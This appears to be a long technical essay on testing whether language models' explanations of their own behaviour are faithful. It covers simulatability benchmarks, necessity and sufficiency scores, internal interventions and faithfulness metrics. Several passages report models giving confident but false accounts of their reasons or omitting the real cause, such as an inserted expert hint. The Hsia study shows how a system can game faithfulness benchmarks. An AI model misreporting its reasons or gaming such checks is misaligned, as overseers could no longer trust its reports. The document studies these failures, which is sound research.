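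A model can score below zero even if its predictions contain some information about its own behaviour. The dummy has an advantage because it uses the actual rate at which each model's answers change. A model could correctly rate some edits as more likely than others to change its answer, but still score below zero because it overestimates the likelihood for all of them.

Some of the improvement came from the models following instructions better. Before training, they often failed to answer in the required format, which was counted as a wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions accounted for 88% of the improvement in Qwen's raw score, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS. They also found that Qwen could sometimes predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, so they don't treat success on the benchmark as evidence of introspection.

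### Prediction is not mechanism

A false explanation can predict a model's behaviour very well if the test inputs never separate the false cause from the real one. Suppose a model uses only salary to judge whether employees will leave, but its explanation is that it uses seniority. Senior staff earn more in most companies, so a reader who believes the explanation will usually predict the model's output correctly. Testing the model on an executive with a very low salary would expose the error.

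Mayne and colleagues would exclude that employee because no such person appears in the real data, and they give this combination as an example of an implausible edit. Their rule makes the test a better guide to how useful an explanation is in ordinary cases, but it also removes inputs that could show which of two related features the model uses. A tester making a causal claim also needs some unusual combinations, and should report those results separately because strange inputs may also make the model behave strangely.

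Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that better predictions alone don't confirm that an explanation gives the model's true criteria. Zeng and colleagues likewise say that their benchmark can't reveal the internal mechanism behind a behaviour. Conversely, a faithful explanation may be useless to a reader. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but no person could use it to predict anything.

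### Wider and shifted inputs

Testing an explanation on inputs less similar to the original question shows how widely it applies. Mayne and colleagues let records differ from the original in up to one, three or five features, and the NSG of Qwen3-32B's explanations fell as the limit rose. On written questions about social stereotypes, Qwen3-32B scored only 9.4% and Gemma-3-27B 2.9%. These questions differ from the medical and financial records in both form and subject, so either difference could explain the low scores.

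*Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the clearest warning against generalising from the positive results. It examined unusual behaviours and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the models' behaviour. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models' claims about what would change their behaviour were confident and specific but often wrong.

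Explanations may therefore help with ordinary judgements about tidy records but fail on the odd behaviour that people most want to understand. The result also shows that one weak predictor isn't enough, because it alone would have made the training look successful.

Some researchers now train models on this kind of test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for written reasoning that lets a simulator predict its answers to altered questions. A fair test of such a model needs simulators and kinds of question that were not used in training, for the same reason that a test for private codes needs an independent reader.

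Most self-descriptions concern free text, where no reader could predict the exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says its news summaries should include the key event. A reader can predict that a summary of a report on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but not how it will do so. The tester should therefore ask about features that are easy to check, such as whether an answer will exceed 50 words or contain a list.

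The most useful new inputs are those for which rival explanations predict different behaviour. In the earlier example, an assistant says it answers in one sentence because it values brevity, when the real cause is a length cap in the company's prompt. Both explanations predict short answers to everyday questions, so more of those questions would not help distinguish them. If a user asks for a detailed 500-word essay, an assistant that merely prefers brevity should write it, but one under a strict cap should still answer in one sentence. The tester should write down both predictions before running the request. A one-sentence answer would count against the assistant's explanation, but it would not show that the cap was responsible, because a habit from training could have the same effect.

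## Testing whether the behaviour depends on the factor described

When rival explanations predict different responses to a request, the model's actual response can show that a description is wrong. But to find out what the behaviour depends on, the tester has to change the possible causes. A reproduction test checks only whether the described factor is sufficient to produce the behaviour. To test whether the factor is also necessary, the tester has to remove it from cases that already show the behaviour and see whether the behaviour persists.

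### A code word and a hurried user

The two tests can give different results, as in this invented example. A company trains its assistant to answer in at most 50 words whenever the prompt contains the code word "heron". The company's phone app adds this word to every message without showing it to users. When someone asks the assistant why it is often brief, it replies, "I keep my answers short when users are in a hurry."

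The tester takes 100 prompts that contain neither the code word nor any sign of hurry, all of which get long answers. Adding "I'm in a hurry" to each prompt makes 90 of the answers short. The tester adds this phrase rather than the assistant's description of how it responds to hurry, because the model might follow the description as an instruction. A sign of hurry is therefore enough to make the answer short in most cases, and the description would probably also pass a reproduction test.

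The tester then collects 100 prompts from the app that got short answers. All of them contain "heron", and 40 also mention a hurry. When the tester deletes the mention of a hurry from those 40, all 40 answers stay short. The tester leaves those mentions out and deletes "heron" from all 100 prompts, and 96 of the answers become long.

The assistant is right about what it would do for a hurried user but wrong about why its answers in the app are short. Sixty of those answers went to people who hadn't mentioned being in a hurry. A reproduction test can't reveal the error because it doesn't examine the short answers in the app. The necessity test reveals it even if the tester doesn't know about the code word. Finding the code word takes more work, such as deleting other parts of the prompts one at a time.

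### Necessity and sufficiency scores

The tester can calculate two scores for each factor:

necessity score = cases where removing the factor stops the behaviour ÷ cases that had both the factor and the behaviour

sufficiency score = cases where adding the factor produces the behaviour ÷ cases that had neither

Hurry has a necessity score of 0 ÷ 40 = 0 and a sufficiency score of 90 ÷ 100 = 0.9. In prompts without hurry, the code word has a necessity score of 96 ÷ 100 = 0.96.

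These scores estimate two probabilities that Tian and Pearl analysed in work first published in 2000. If x is the factor, y is the behaviour and the vertical bar means "given that", the probabilities are:

probability of necessity = P(y would not have happened without x | x and y both happened)

probability of sufficiency = P(y would have happened with x | neither x nor y happened)

Medical researchers can't measure either one directly, because they can't observe the same person both with and without an exposure. Tian and Pearl therefore worked out which values are compatible with the data researchers have. If a disease is RR times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people, and the two groups are otherwise comparable, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 1/RR. Someone testing a language model, however, can run the same prompt with and without the factor.

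The formula is still useful to someone who has only a log of past conversations. Suppose that 90% of messages mentioning a hurry got short answers, compared with 30% of the others. The ratio is 3, so if the two groups of messages are otherwise alike, the probability that the hurry was necessary is at least 1 − 1/3, or about 67%. But if people in a hurry tend to use the phone app, their messages will contain "heron" more often, and hurry will look responsible for the code word's effect.

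The scores describe a model, not the world it makes predictions about. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) defines both properties in terms of changes to the inputs of a fixed, trained model. A low salary can be necessary for a model's prediction that an employee will leave, even if low pay doesn't make real employees leave.

### How well models name the factors that matter

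*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) used such scores to check what models say about their own decisions. In one task, the model read a client profile with 18 fields, such as age, income and financial goals, and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages drawn from eight categories, such as profanity or attempts to extract data. Each task had 100 made-up cases.

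The model also had to rank the three factors that had influenced it most. Its instructions told it to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different, and whether that factor alone would determine the outcome, so a poor result can't be blamed on a vague question. The study covers eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

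The researchers scored each factor f with three runs per score:

PN(f) = runs in which the decision changes when only f changes ÷ valid runs

PS(f) = runs in which the decision stays the same when f stays and the other factors go ÷ valid runs

PN is the necessity score and PS the sufficiency score. This version of PS starts from the original decision and removes everything except the factor, whereas Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency starts from a case without the behaviour and adds the factor. Removal suits a task like choosing an advisor, where every input leads to some choice, so there is no case without the behaviour.

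These are the averages across the eight models:

| | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The rank correlations compare the model's order with the order of the measured scores. A value of 1 means the orders match, and random orders would average 0. Swapping two neighbours in a list of three gives 0.5, so three of the four averages are lower than a model would score by making that mistake every time. The correlations also varied widely between models. On prompt risk, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini and 0.014 for Haiku.

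In more than half of the advisor decisions, the model left out a factor that scored higher than one it had named. The strongest unnamed factor had an average necessity score of 0.698, compared with 0.731 for the factor the model put first, 0.583 for the second and 0.482 for the third.

This comparison favours the unnamed factors, however. Each profile has 15 of them, each scored on only three runs, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring one, so some will have come out on top by chance. A tester should run that factor again before concluding that the model left out something important. The lower rates for prompt risk aren't clear evidence of better explanations either, because a prompt with at most four risky passages gives the model little to leave out.

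When explaining their ratings of prompt risk, the models cited jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules) more often than any other risk. But harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had higher necessity and sufficiency scores, so someone who read only the explanations would misjudge what drives the ratings.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. Without reasoning, it left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of advisor decisions, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the factors it named did not improve steadily with more reasoning.

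### The size of the change

A necessity score depends on how the tester changes the factor. For advisor choice, Pawar and colleagues normally replaced a value with the most different one available, such as the highest income bracket for the lowest. In a comparison using Opus and Haiku, this gave the three named factors average necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322. Marking the value as unknown instead gave lower scores of 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254, with the factors in the same order.

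They also tried much smaller changes. On prompt risk, replacing the passage the model ranked first with one from a different category changed the rating 70.6% of the time. Replacing it with one from the same category still changed the rating 31.1% of the time, with similar figures for the second and third factors (33.1% and 30.7%). The category of risk was still present after these same-category replacements, so the changes in rating must have come from the wording, the severity of the passage or chance. A necessity score of 0.3 on this task is therefore weak evidence that the category mattered.

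Testers need two baselines: how often the output changes when they rerun the same prompt, and how often it changes when they reword the factor but keep its meaning. Deleting the factor can also leave an odd input that changes the output for other reasons. The text-deletion scores of ERASER, an older benchmark for explanations, have the same weakness.

### Backup causes and joint causes

Even a careful necessity test can miss a real cause if another cause produces the same behaviour. In the invented example, 40 of the app's prompts contained both "heron" and a mention of hurry. Deleting only the mention of hurry left all 40 answers short. Deleting only "heron" would also leave about 36 of them short, because a mention of hurry alone produces a short answer 90% of the time. Each factor is a *backup cause* for the other, so neither looks necessary when tested alone, though almost all the answers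 become long when the tester deletes both.

Joint causes create the opposite problem. Suppose an assistant refuses a request only if it both names a prescription drug and asks for a dose. Adding a prescription drug's name to ordinary requests produces no refusals, and neither does asking for a dose of table salt. Neither factor is sufficient, but removing either one from a refused request ends the refusal. If the assistant says, "I refuse because you named a prescription drug," it has named a real cause that fails a sufficiency test.

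Testing the two factors together separates these cases:

| Change to the prompt | Backup causes | Joint causes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one factor | Behaviour continues | Behaviour stops |
| Remove both factors | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |
| Add one factor | Behaviour appears | Behaviour does not appear |
| Add both factors | Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for the components inside a model, treating their connections as logic gates. An AND gate needs all its inputs, like a joint cause, while an OR gate needs only one, like a backup cause. Experiments that disrupt parts of a normal run can find every input to an AND gate but not every input to an OR gate. The reverse is true of experiments that restore parts of a disrupted run. Researchers who use only one kind of experiment will therefore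 miss some causes, however many runs they do.

In the advisor results, changing one of the three named factors altered the choice 58.4% of the time on average, but keeping only one of them preserved the choice just 26.4% of the time. This suggests that the models weighed several facts about a client together. The 26.4% figure may also be low partly because the models were judging unusual profiles, with 17 of the 18 fields marked as unknown.

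Pawar and colleagues compared sets of named factors with sets of unnamed ones and found them about equally strong. But they averaged the scores of the individual factors instead of changing the factors together, so the comparison can't reveal backup or joint causes.

Testing every possible set quickly becomes impractical. A profile with 18 fields has 153 pairs and 816 sets of three. It is cheaper to start with the description as a whole:

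1. Remove every factor that the description names. If the behaviour continues, something the description leaves out is enough to cause it.
2. Keep the named factors and remove the others. If the behaviour stops, the description leaves out something that the behaviour needs.
3. If the named factors pass both tests, take them out one at a time to find the smallest set that still passes.

Removing many factors at once disturbs the prompt more than removing one, so the tester should also remove an equal number of factors the description doesn't name and compare the results. The clauses of a description can also hide each other's effects, but this test changes the original prompts, not the description.

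### Intervening inside the model

Changing a prompt shows which parts of it affect the answer, but not how the model uses them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised that Austin is the answer to questions like this about Dallas. Replacing Dallas with Oakland doesn't show which method it used, because the model could reach "Sacramento" either way.

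In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed Claude's activations to test whether its behaviour depended on the factors they had identified. They first trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million *features*, or patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used it to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence one another and the answer. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas in the graph activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin".

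The graph was only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. In a necessity test of an internal step, they suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, and Claude named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found with the Oakland prompt. Claude answered "Sacramento", even though its prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the swap is strong evidence that Claude used the Texas step.

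But Claude seems to use the shortcut as well, since the graph contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin. These may act as a backup cause. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. If Claude said that it had first identified the state and then the capital, its account would be true but incomplete.

*ADAG* (2026) reports a weaker effect for a similar question in Llama 3.1 8B, where software grouped and labelled the features. Altering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, compared with 94–97% for three groups that made little difference. A backup route could explain why "Austin" was still the most likely answer, but so could an incomplete group of features or too small a change.

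An arithmetic example bears more directly on self-descriptions. Claude correctly added 36 and 59. When the researchers asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed a different method. Some features estimated the sum at about 92 while others computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95.

Claude's description would pass a reproduction test, because a model that follows the school method also gets 95. Changing the numbers would do little to distinguish the two methods, as both give the right answer to most sums. The internal evidence counts against the description. In a related task, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9. Claude's prediction of a year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the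 feature helps determine the last digit.

This kind of evidence is hard to get. The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even then, a trained person usually needed one to two hours to understand a graph, and follow-up experiments could take longer. Šekrst and Geld add that the features belong to the substitute model, so an explanation based on them may not fit the original model. They still consider the Dallas experiment the best available standard because the researchers observed the effect in Claude's own answers.

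Smaller open models are now much easier to study. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) analyses similar questions in Gemma-2-2B using a public set of about 2.5 million features and an online service that generates attribution graphs. Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't do this kind of analysis.

### Testing the concepts in an explanation

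Lindsey and colleagues worked out an explanation from the model's activity. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) start from the model's own explanation and look inside the model for the concepts that explanation mentions, using one of two methods depending on the task.

For questions with an intermediate step, the researchers check whether the model represents that step. One question asks for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The intermediate step is identifying Ingmar Bergman, and the answer is Sweden. A second model extracts the name that the explanation gives for this step. The researchers then take activations from selected layers and put them into words using a method called Patchscopes. They count the explanation as faithful if the name appears at least once in the resulting text.

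When the answer was right, 48.4% of explanations passed for the smallest Gemma 2 model and 68.8% for the largest. For 15% to 20% of right answers, the explanation was correct but the researchers couldn't find its intermediate step in the activations. They call this an "explainer parrot", meaning that the model gives the expected explanation without having reasoned that way. An input test would probably miss such a case, since both the answer and the explanation are correct. But Patchscopes may have failed to detect the step, or the step may have been in a layer the researchers didn't check. Finding the step also doesn't prove that the model used it.

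Bhan and colleagues use a stronger test for text classification, in which they remove a concept from the model's activations. To find the direction that represents "economic trends", for example, they subtract the average activation for texts without this concept from the average for texts with it. They then gradually remove this direction and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. This tests whether the concept is necessary for the answer, even if the concept runs through a whole article and can't be cleanly deleted from the text.

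By this measure, between 53% and 96% of the concepts in explanations of correct answers were important, depending on the model and the set of texts. As written, the published formula counts a concept as important when removing it makes the answer more likely. A necessity test should count it as important when removing it makes the answer less likely, so anyone reusing the method should check the sign.

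The method requires access to the activations, a list of relevant concepts and thousands of texts with labels for those concepts. It can't test an explanation that mentions a concept outside the list or one that the researchers can't reliably detect in the activations.

Changes to a model's internals need controls, just as changes to its prompt do. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations mentioned the expert as the reason. Changing the input was enough to show that the explanations left out a major cause.

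Eftekharizadeh also examined whether the models used the information about the expert internally while writing their explanations. In one model, a direction in the activations predicted very accurately which answer the expert had supposedly chosen. Altering the activations along this direction changed the explanation's next-word probabilities more than altering them along a comparable random direction. But a direction calculated in the same way from scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the expert had named.

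Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment didn't establish whether the models used the information, since they might have used it in some other way. *NeuroFaith*'s removal test would benefit from the same control, because it counts a concept if removing it has a statistically significant effect, and removing a direction calculated from scrambled labels might also have one.

### Reading the two results together

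The table below shows what a tester may conclude about a factor named in a description, provided that the tester chose the cut-offs for both scores in advance and that suitable controls had much smaller effects. The conclusions apply to the kinds of prompt tested.

| | Removing the factor stops the behaviour | Removing the factor doesn't stop the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding the factor produces the behaviour** | The description names a cause of the behaviour. There may be other causes, and the steps inside the model remain unknown. | The factor can cause the behaviour, but something else was enough in these cases. Remove the factor together with other candidates to check for a backup cause. The hurried user belongs here. |
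| **Adding the factor doesn't produce the behaviour** | The factor is probably part of a joint cause, so the description is incomplete. Add the factor together with other candidates to find the rest. | There is no evidence yet that the factor matters. Try larger changes and sets of factors before rejecting the description, because the factor could be part of a joint cause that has a backup. |

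## How faithfulness scores mislead

Researchers who compare many explanations usually use standard scores based on tests of necessity and sufficiency. Most of these scores apply to explanations of a single answer, whereas a reproduction test applies to a description of recurring behaviour. But researchers have studied the scores for longer and know more about how they fail, and each fault has a counterpart in the reproduction test.

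### ERASER's two scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, created a benchmark for *rationales*, the words in an input that supposedly led a model to its answer. If a model classifies a film review as positive, its rationale might be "the acting is great". The benchmark compares the model's confidence in its answer on different versions of the text:

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the rationale

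sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the rationale alone

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.90 on the full review, 0.30 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and a high value is good because it means the confidence depended on the rationale. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and a low value is good because it means the rationale alone preserved nearly all of the confidence.

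Later papers changed the sign or scale of sufficiency so that higher scores are better. The same rationale scores −0.05 under the formula in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) and 0.95 under the formula in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020). Anyone comparing published figures should check the formula first.

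The scores also need a baseline, because removing any words may lower a model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore scored random words too. On film reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.187 for words chosen by LIME, which alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the results. Random words thus scored almost a third as high as LIME's, although choosing them required no knowledge of the model. The researchers offered their scores as a starting point, without claiming they were the best.

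A reproduction test covers only the sufficiency half of this pair.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A review with its key words cut out rarely reads like normal text. Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that if a model does worse on such text, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument needed strengthening. Removing the words certainly caused the drop for one particular trained model, but the size of the drop may depend on things nobody wants an explanation to measure.

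In one thought experiment, a model is trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a tester replaces it with a blank marker and subtracts the model's confidence on the marker from its confidence on the word. But the marker never appeared in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on arbitrary details such as the random numbers training started from. Two models that learned exactly the same thing about "awful" could therefore get different importance scores for it.

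Hooker and colleagues' remedy was to delete the words from the training data as well and retrain the model, so that it gets used to text with gaps. Hsia and colleagues object that this tests a new model instead of the one being explained. Hase and colleagues instead add the gaps during the original training. Each training example appears twice, once in full and once with between half and 95% of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets. It allows testers to score individual explanations of the model they use, but not if that model has already been trained without gaps and they can't retrain it.

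Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, propose a fix for models that are already trained. They set a random part of each word's embedding to zero, so no word disappears completely. The size of that part depends on how important the word supposedly is. This method requires access to the embeddings, so a tester who can only send prompts has to replace words with natural alternatives instead of deleting them.

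Reproduction tests also use strange inputs. "Give me a lack answer" is not a normal request, and "I keep my answers short" is an unusual system prompt because such prompts normally address the model as "you". If the description fails to reproduce the behaviour, the tester should try "You keep your answers short" before concluding that the content is wrong. If it succeeds, the tester can use equally strange control texts to measure how much of the effect comes from the strangeness.

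### Good rationales with bad scores

Carton and colleagues applied the two faithfulness scores to rationales that people had marked in six datasets, and many scored badly. Sufficiency was lower with RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested, than with much simpler models on five of the six datasets.

A low faithfulness score can be correct. People mark the words that make an answer right, but a model may reach the same answer from other words, which makes the human rationale plausible but unfaithful. Some people also marked too few words. One annotator marked the evidence for an album's release date but left out the album's title, and the model could do almost nothing with the marked words alone.

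Other cases do show a fault in the score. One dataset contains comments labelled for whether they include a personal attack. The annotator found no attack to mark in the harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one", so the rationale was empty. It had a sufficiency of 0.971, on a scale where 1 is best, because the model answered "no attack" by default, even when given no text.

Carton and colleagues' repair is to measure the model's confidence on an empty input and rescale both scores:

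normalised comprehensiveness = (full text − without rationale) ÷ (full text − empty input)

normalised sufficiency = (rationale alone − empty input) ÷ (full text − empty input)

These are simplified versions for cases where confidence falls whenever text is removed. In the film review example, suppose the model has a confidence of 0.20 on an empty input. Normalised sufficiency is then (0.85 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.93. If the confidence on an empty input is 0.80, it is (0.85 − 0.80) ÷ (0.90 − 0.80), or 0.50. The rationale is the same, but the second score is lower because the model already had most of its confidence on an empty input. After this correction, the rationales for harmless comments scored barely better than empty ones.

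The gap-closed formula already corrects for the model's default behaviour, but it exaggerates small changes when the default is close to the target. If a model writes three sentences by default and the target is two, a description that removes half a sentence on average closes 50% of the gap. Testers should choose behaviours that differ clearly from the default and report the raw counts alongside the percentage.

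### Better scores without better explanations

Hsia and colleagues greatly raised a model's ERASER scores without changing its answers or rationales on ordinary reviews. They could do this because a text with words missing is easy to recognise.

They trained a detector to tell whether an input was a full review, a rationale alone or a review without its rationale. Full reviews still went to the original model. The system reported a confidence of 1 in the original answer when the detector recognised a rationale alone, and 0 when the detector recognised a review without its rationale. In the example above, this would change 0.85 to 1 and 0.30 to 0.

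On film reviews, the trick raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one common way of choosing rationales, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random words. LIME scored 0.38 without the trick, so a person reading only the scores would conclude that random words explain the model better than LIME does.

An independent evaluator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. EVAL-X is a separate model, trained on texts with random gaps, that predicts the answer from the rationale alone. It should expose rationales that secretly signal the answer, such as a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues evaded it with a method that took only the answer from the model. They looked up which words are most typical of positive and negative reviews, then highlighted the words that matched that answer. With ten highlighted words, EVAL-X predicted the right answer 83.7% of the time, close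 enough to the model's own 92.5% for the method to escape detection.

Hsia and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. Their experiment shows that the scores would not reveal such a detector if a model contained one, though it doesn't show that ordinary models do. A high score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness if someone has trained or selected a system to get it. Hsia and colleagues offer no corrected formula. The practical precaution is to check the system with a different kind of test that played no part in training or selection.

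The gap closed can also rise when the description hasn't improved. For example, if a developer trains a model to follow instructions more closely, the description "I answer in a single sentence" will produce shorter answers than before, although neither the description nor the reason for the original habit has changed. Comparing the description with a plain instruction, such as "Answer in one sentence", on the same model corrects for this. Selecting the best of many descriptions can also raise the score, and joint training can raise it through private codes.

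### Explanations that give away the answer

Researchers often score a free-text explanation by how much it helps another model predict the answer. An explanation can score well just because it gives the answer away, a problem called *leakage*. For example, "The answer is B because B is the best option" tells the other model the answer but gives no reasons for it.

An explanation can also leak the answer in less obvious ways. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) studies a task in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Explanations of the form "A is a B" usually accompany the answer "follows", and "A is not a B" usually accompanies "contradicts", so a predictor can learn to look for the word "not" and ignore the rest of the explanation.

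A 2020 paper led by Hase introduced *leakage-adjusted simulatability* to correct for explanations that give away the answer. The researchers first show the predictor the explanation without the question. If the predictor can name the answer, they classify the explanation as leaking. They then measure how much explanations improve prediction in the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, and average the two results.

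Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other ten reduce it by 10 points. The ordinary average is a 26-point improvement, but the adjusted average, which weights the two groups equally, is (30 − 10) ÷ 2 = 10 points. The adjustment limits the influence of leakage without removing it, and here half the score depends on ten explanations.

Sia and colleagues test an explanation without a predictor, by using it to rewrite the question and putting the new question to the original model. If the model accepts "The dog is barking at the girl" with the explanation "the dog is an animal", it should also accept "The animal is barking at the girl". The questions need careful rewriting, since simply swapping words can turn "the boy is outside" into "the boy is a tire swing". Normalized Simulatability Gain also reduces leakage by testing on a different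 question from the one explained.

A reproduction test scores a description by how well it reproduces the behaviour, so it rewards leakage, where the description simply states the behaviour. In "I answer in a single sentence because I value brevity", the first half can be enough to reproduce the behaviour fully, and the score then provides no evidence about the second half. To check the reason, the tester should put only "I value brevity" in the prompt. Even a pass would show only that this reason is enough to produce the behaviour, not that it was the original cause.

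### FRAME's rules for a good score

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three axioms for judging scores that measure how well an explanation fits a model's answer:

1. The highest score should go to an explanation that simply repeats the model's answer, since nothing can fit the answer better.
2. Rewording an explanation should hardly change its score, but changing its meaning should.
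3. The score should not depend on how good the model is at the task.

None of the existing scores that Chan and colleagues tested met all three requirements. One reason was that the predictors were language models that already knew a lot about the task. On one dataset, giving such a predictor the model's own answer improved its predictions by only 9.1 percentage points, because the predictor could guess most answers from the questions. When Chan and colleagues replaced it with a predictor that learned only from the model's answers, the improvement rose to 54.8 points. The difference in improvement between questions the model got right and those it got wrong fell from 33.0 points to 1.9.

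The researchers ran a similar experiment with five people. Because people can't forget what they know, the researchers disguised the text by shifting every letter forward by one, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The participants had to learn the model's habits from patterns in the disguised examples. Giving them the model's answer improved their predictions by 71.6 points, compared with 51.6 for ordinary text.

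On two of the three datasets, an older score responded far more strongly than the new one to changes in meaning. The first axiom also makes complete leakage the ideal, so a score can satisfy it perfectly and reveal nothing about the model's reasons. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the answer provides very little information about a model's reasoning and conclude that research should move beyond such scores.

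The axioms are still useful for checking the gap-closed score, with the instruction that produced the training examples as the reference. Gemma's gibberish closed 127% of the gap, which breaks the first axiom. The other two axioms support testing a description by paraphrasing it, reversing it, and comparing its score with the trained word's score.

### Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word

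Another family of tests changes the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the change. Atanasova and colleagues introduced the *Counterfactual Test* in 2023. They insert a word into a question and, if the model's answer changes, look for the word in its explanation. The score is the share of insertions that changed the answer and were mentioned in the explanation, out of all insertions that changed the answer.

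In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. The model was 99.8% confident that the text didn't settle whether the man was outdoors. When they changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it became 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

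The test is easy to beat. A model that copies the whole question into every explanation mentions every influential word and scores 100%. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that had no influence. Their score, *Phi-CCT*, is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. It equals

Phi-CCT = (h − f) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(m(1 − m))

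where h is the share of influential words mentioned, f is the share of other words mentioned, p is the share of insertions that were influential and m is the share mentioned overall. If explanations mention both kinds of word equally often, h − f is zero and so is the expected score. Copying everything no longer helps.

But the score now depends on *verbosity*, meaning how much the explanations include. Most random insertions do nothing. On one dataset, only 1.4% changed Qwen's answer. A long explanation then has many chances to mention a harmless word and very few to mention an influential one. This invented example compares short and long explanations from the same model:

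| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 50% | 90% |
| Other words mentioned | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-CCT if 2% of insertions are influential | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Phi-CCT if 50% are influential | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The short explanations look twice as faithful when influential words are rare, and slightly less faithful when influential words are common. This difference comes only from the mix of words the tester inserted, since the explanations are the same in both cases.

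To address this, Siegel and colleagues ask for explanations of five lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". They plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned and measure the area under the curve. This score, *F-AUROC*, is 0.5 for a model whose mentions carry no information and 1 for a perfect model. The short and long explanations in the table would together give about 0.83, whatever the mixture. But F-AUROC measures what a model can do across a range of lengths, so it doesn't show whether one particular explanation is faithful.

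Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models scored higher on every faithfulness measure. But the questions were about ordinary common sense, and Siegel and colleagues warn that on such questions a good model seldom has to choose between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. The tests also cover only the inserted word, so an explanation that correctly mentions "greyish" may still be wrong about everything else.

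Long self-descriptions have an advantage in a reproduction test because one true trait can make up for nine false ones. The tester should compare descriptions of similar length and report how many claims in each are false.

### Training models on the mention test

In July 2026, *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* turned the mention test into a training reward. The model earned a point if its explanation mentioned an inserted word that had changed its answer, or omitted one that had not. After training on random words, Llama-3.1-8B reached a Phi-CCT of 0.536 and Qwen3-8B reached 0.404.

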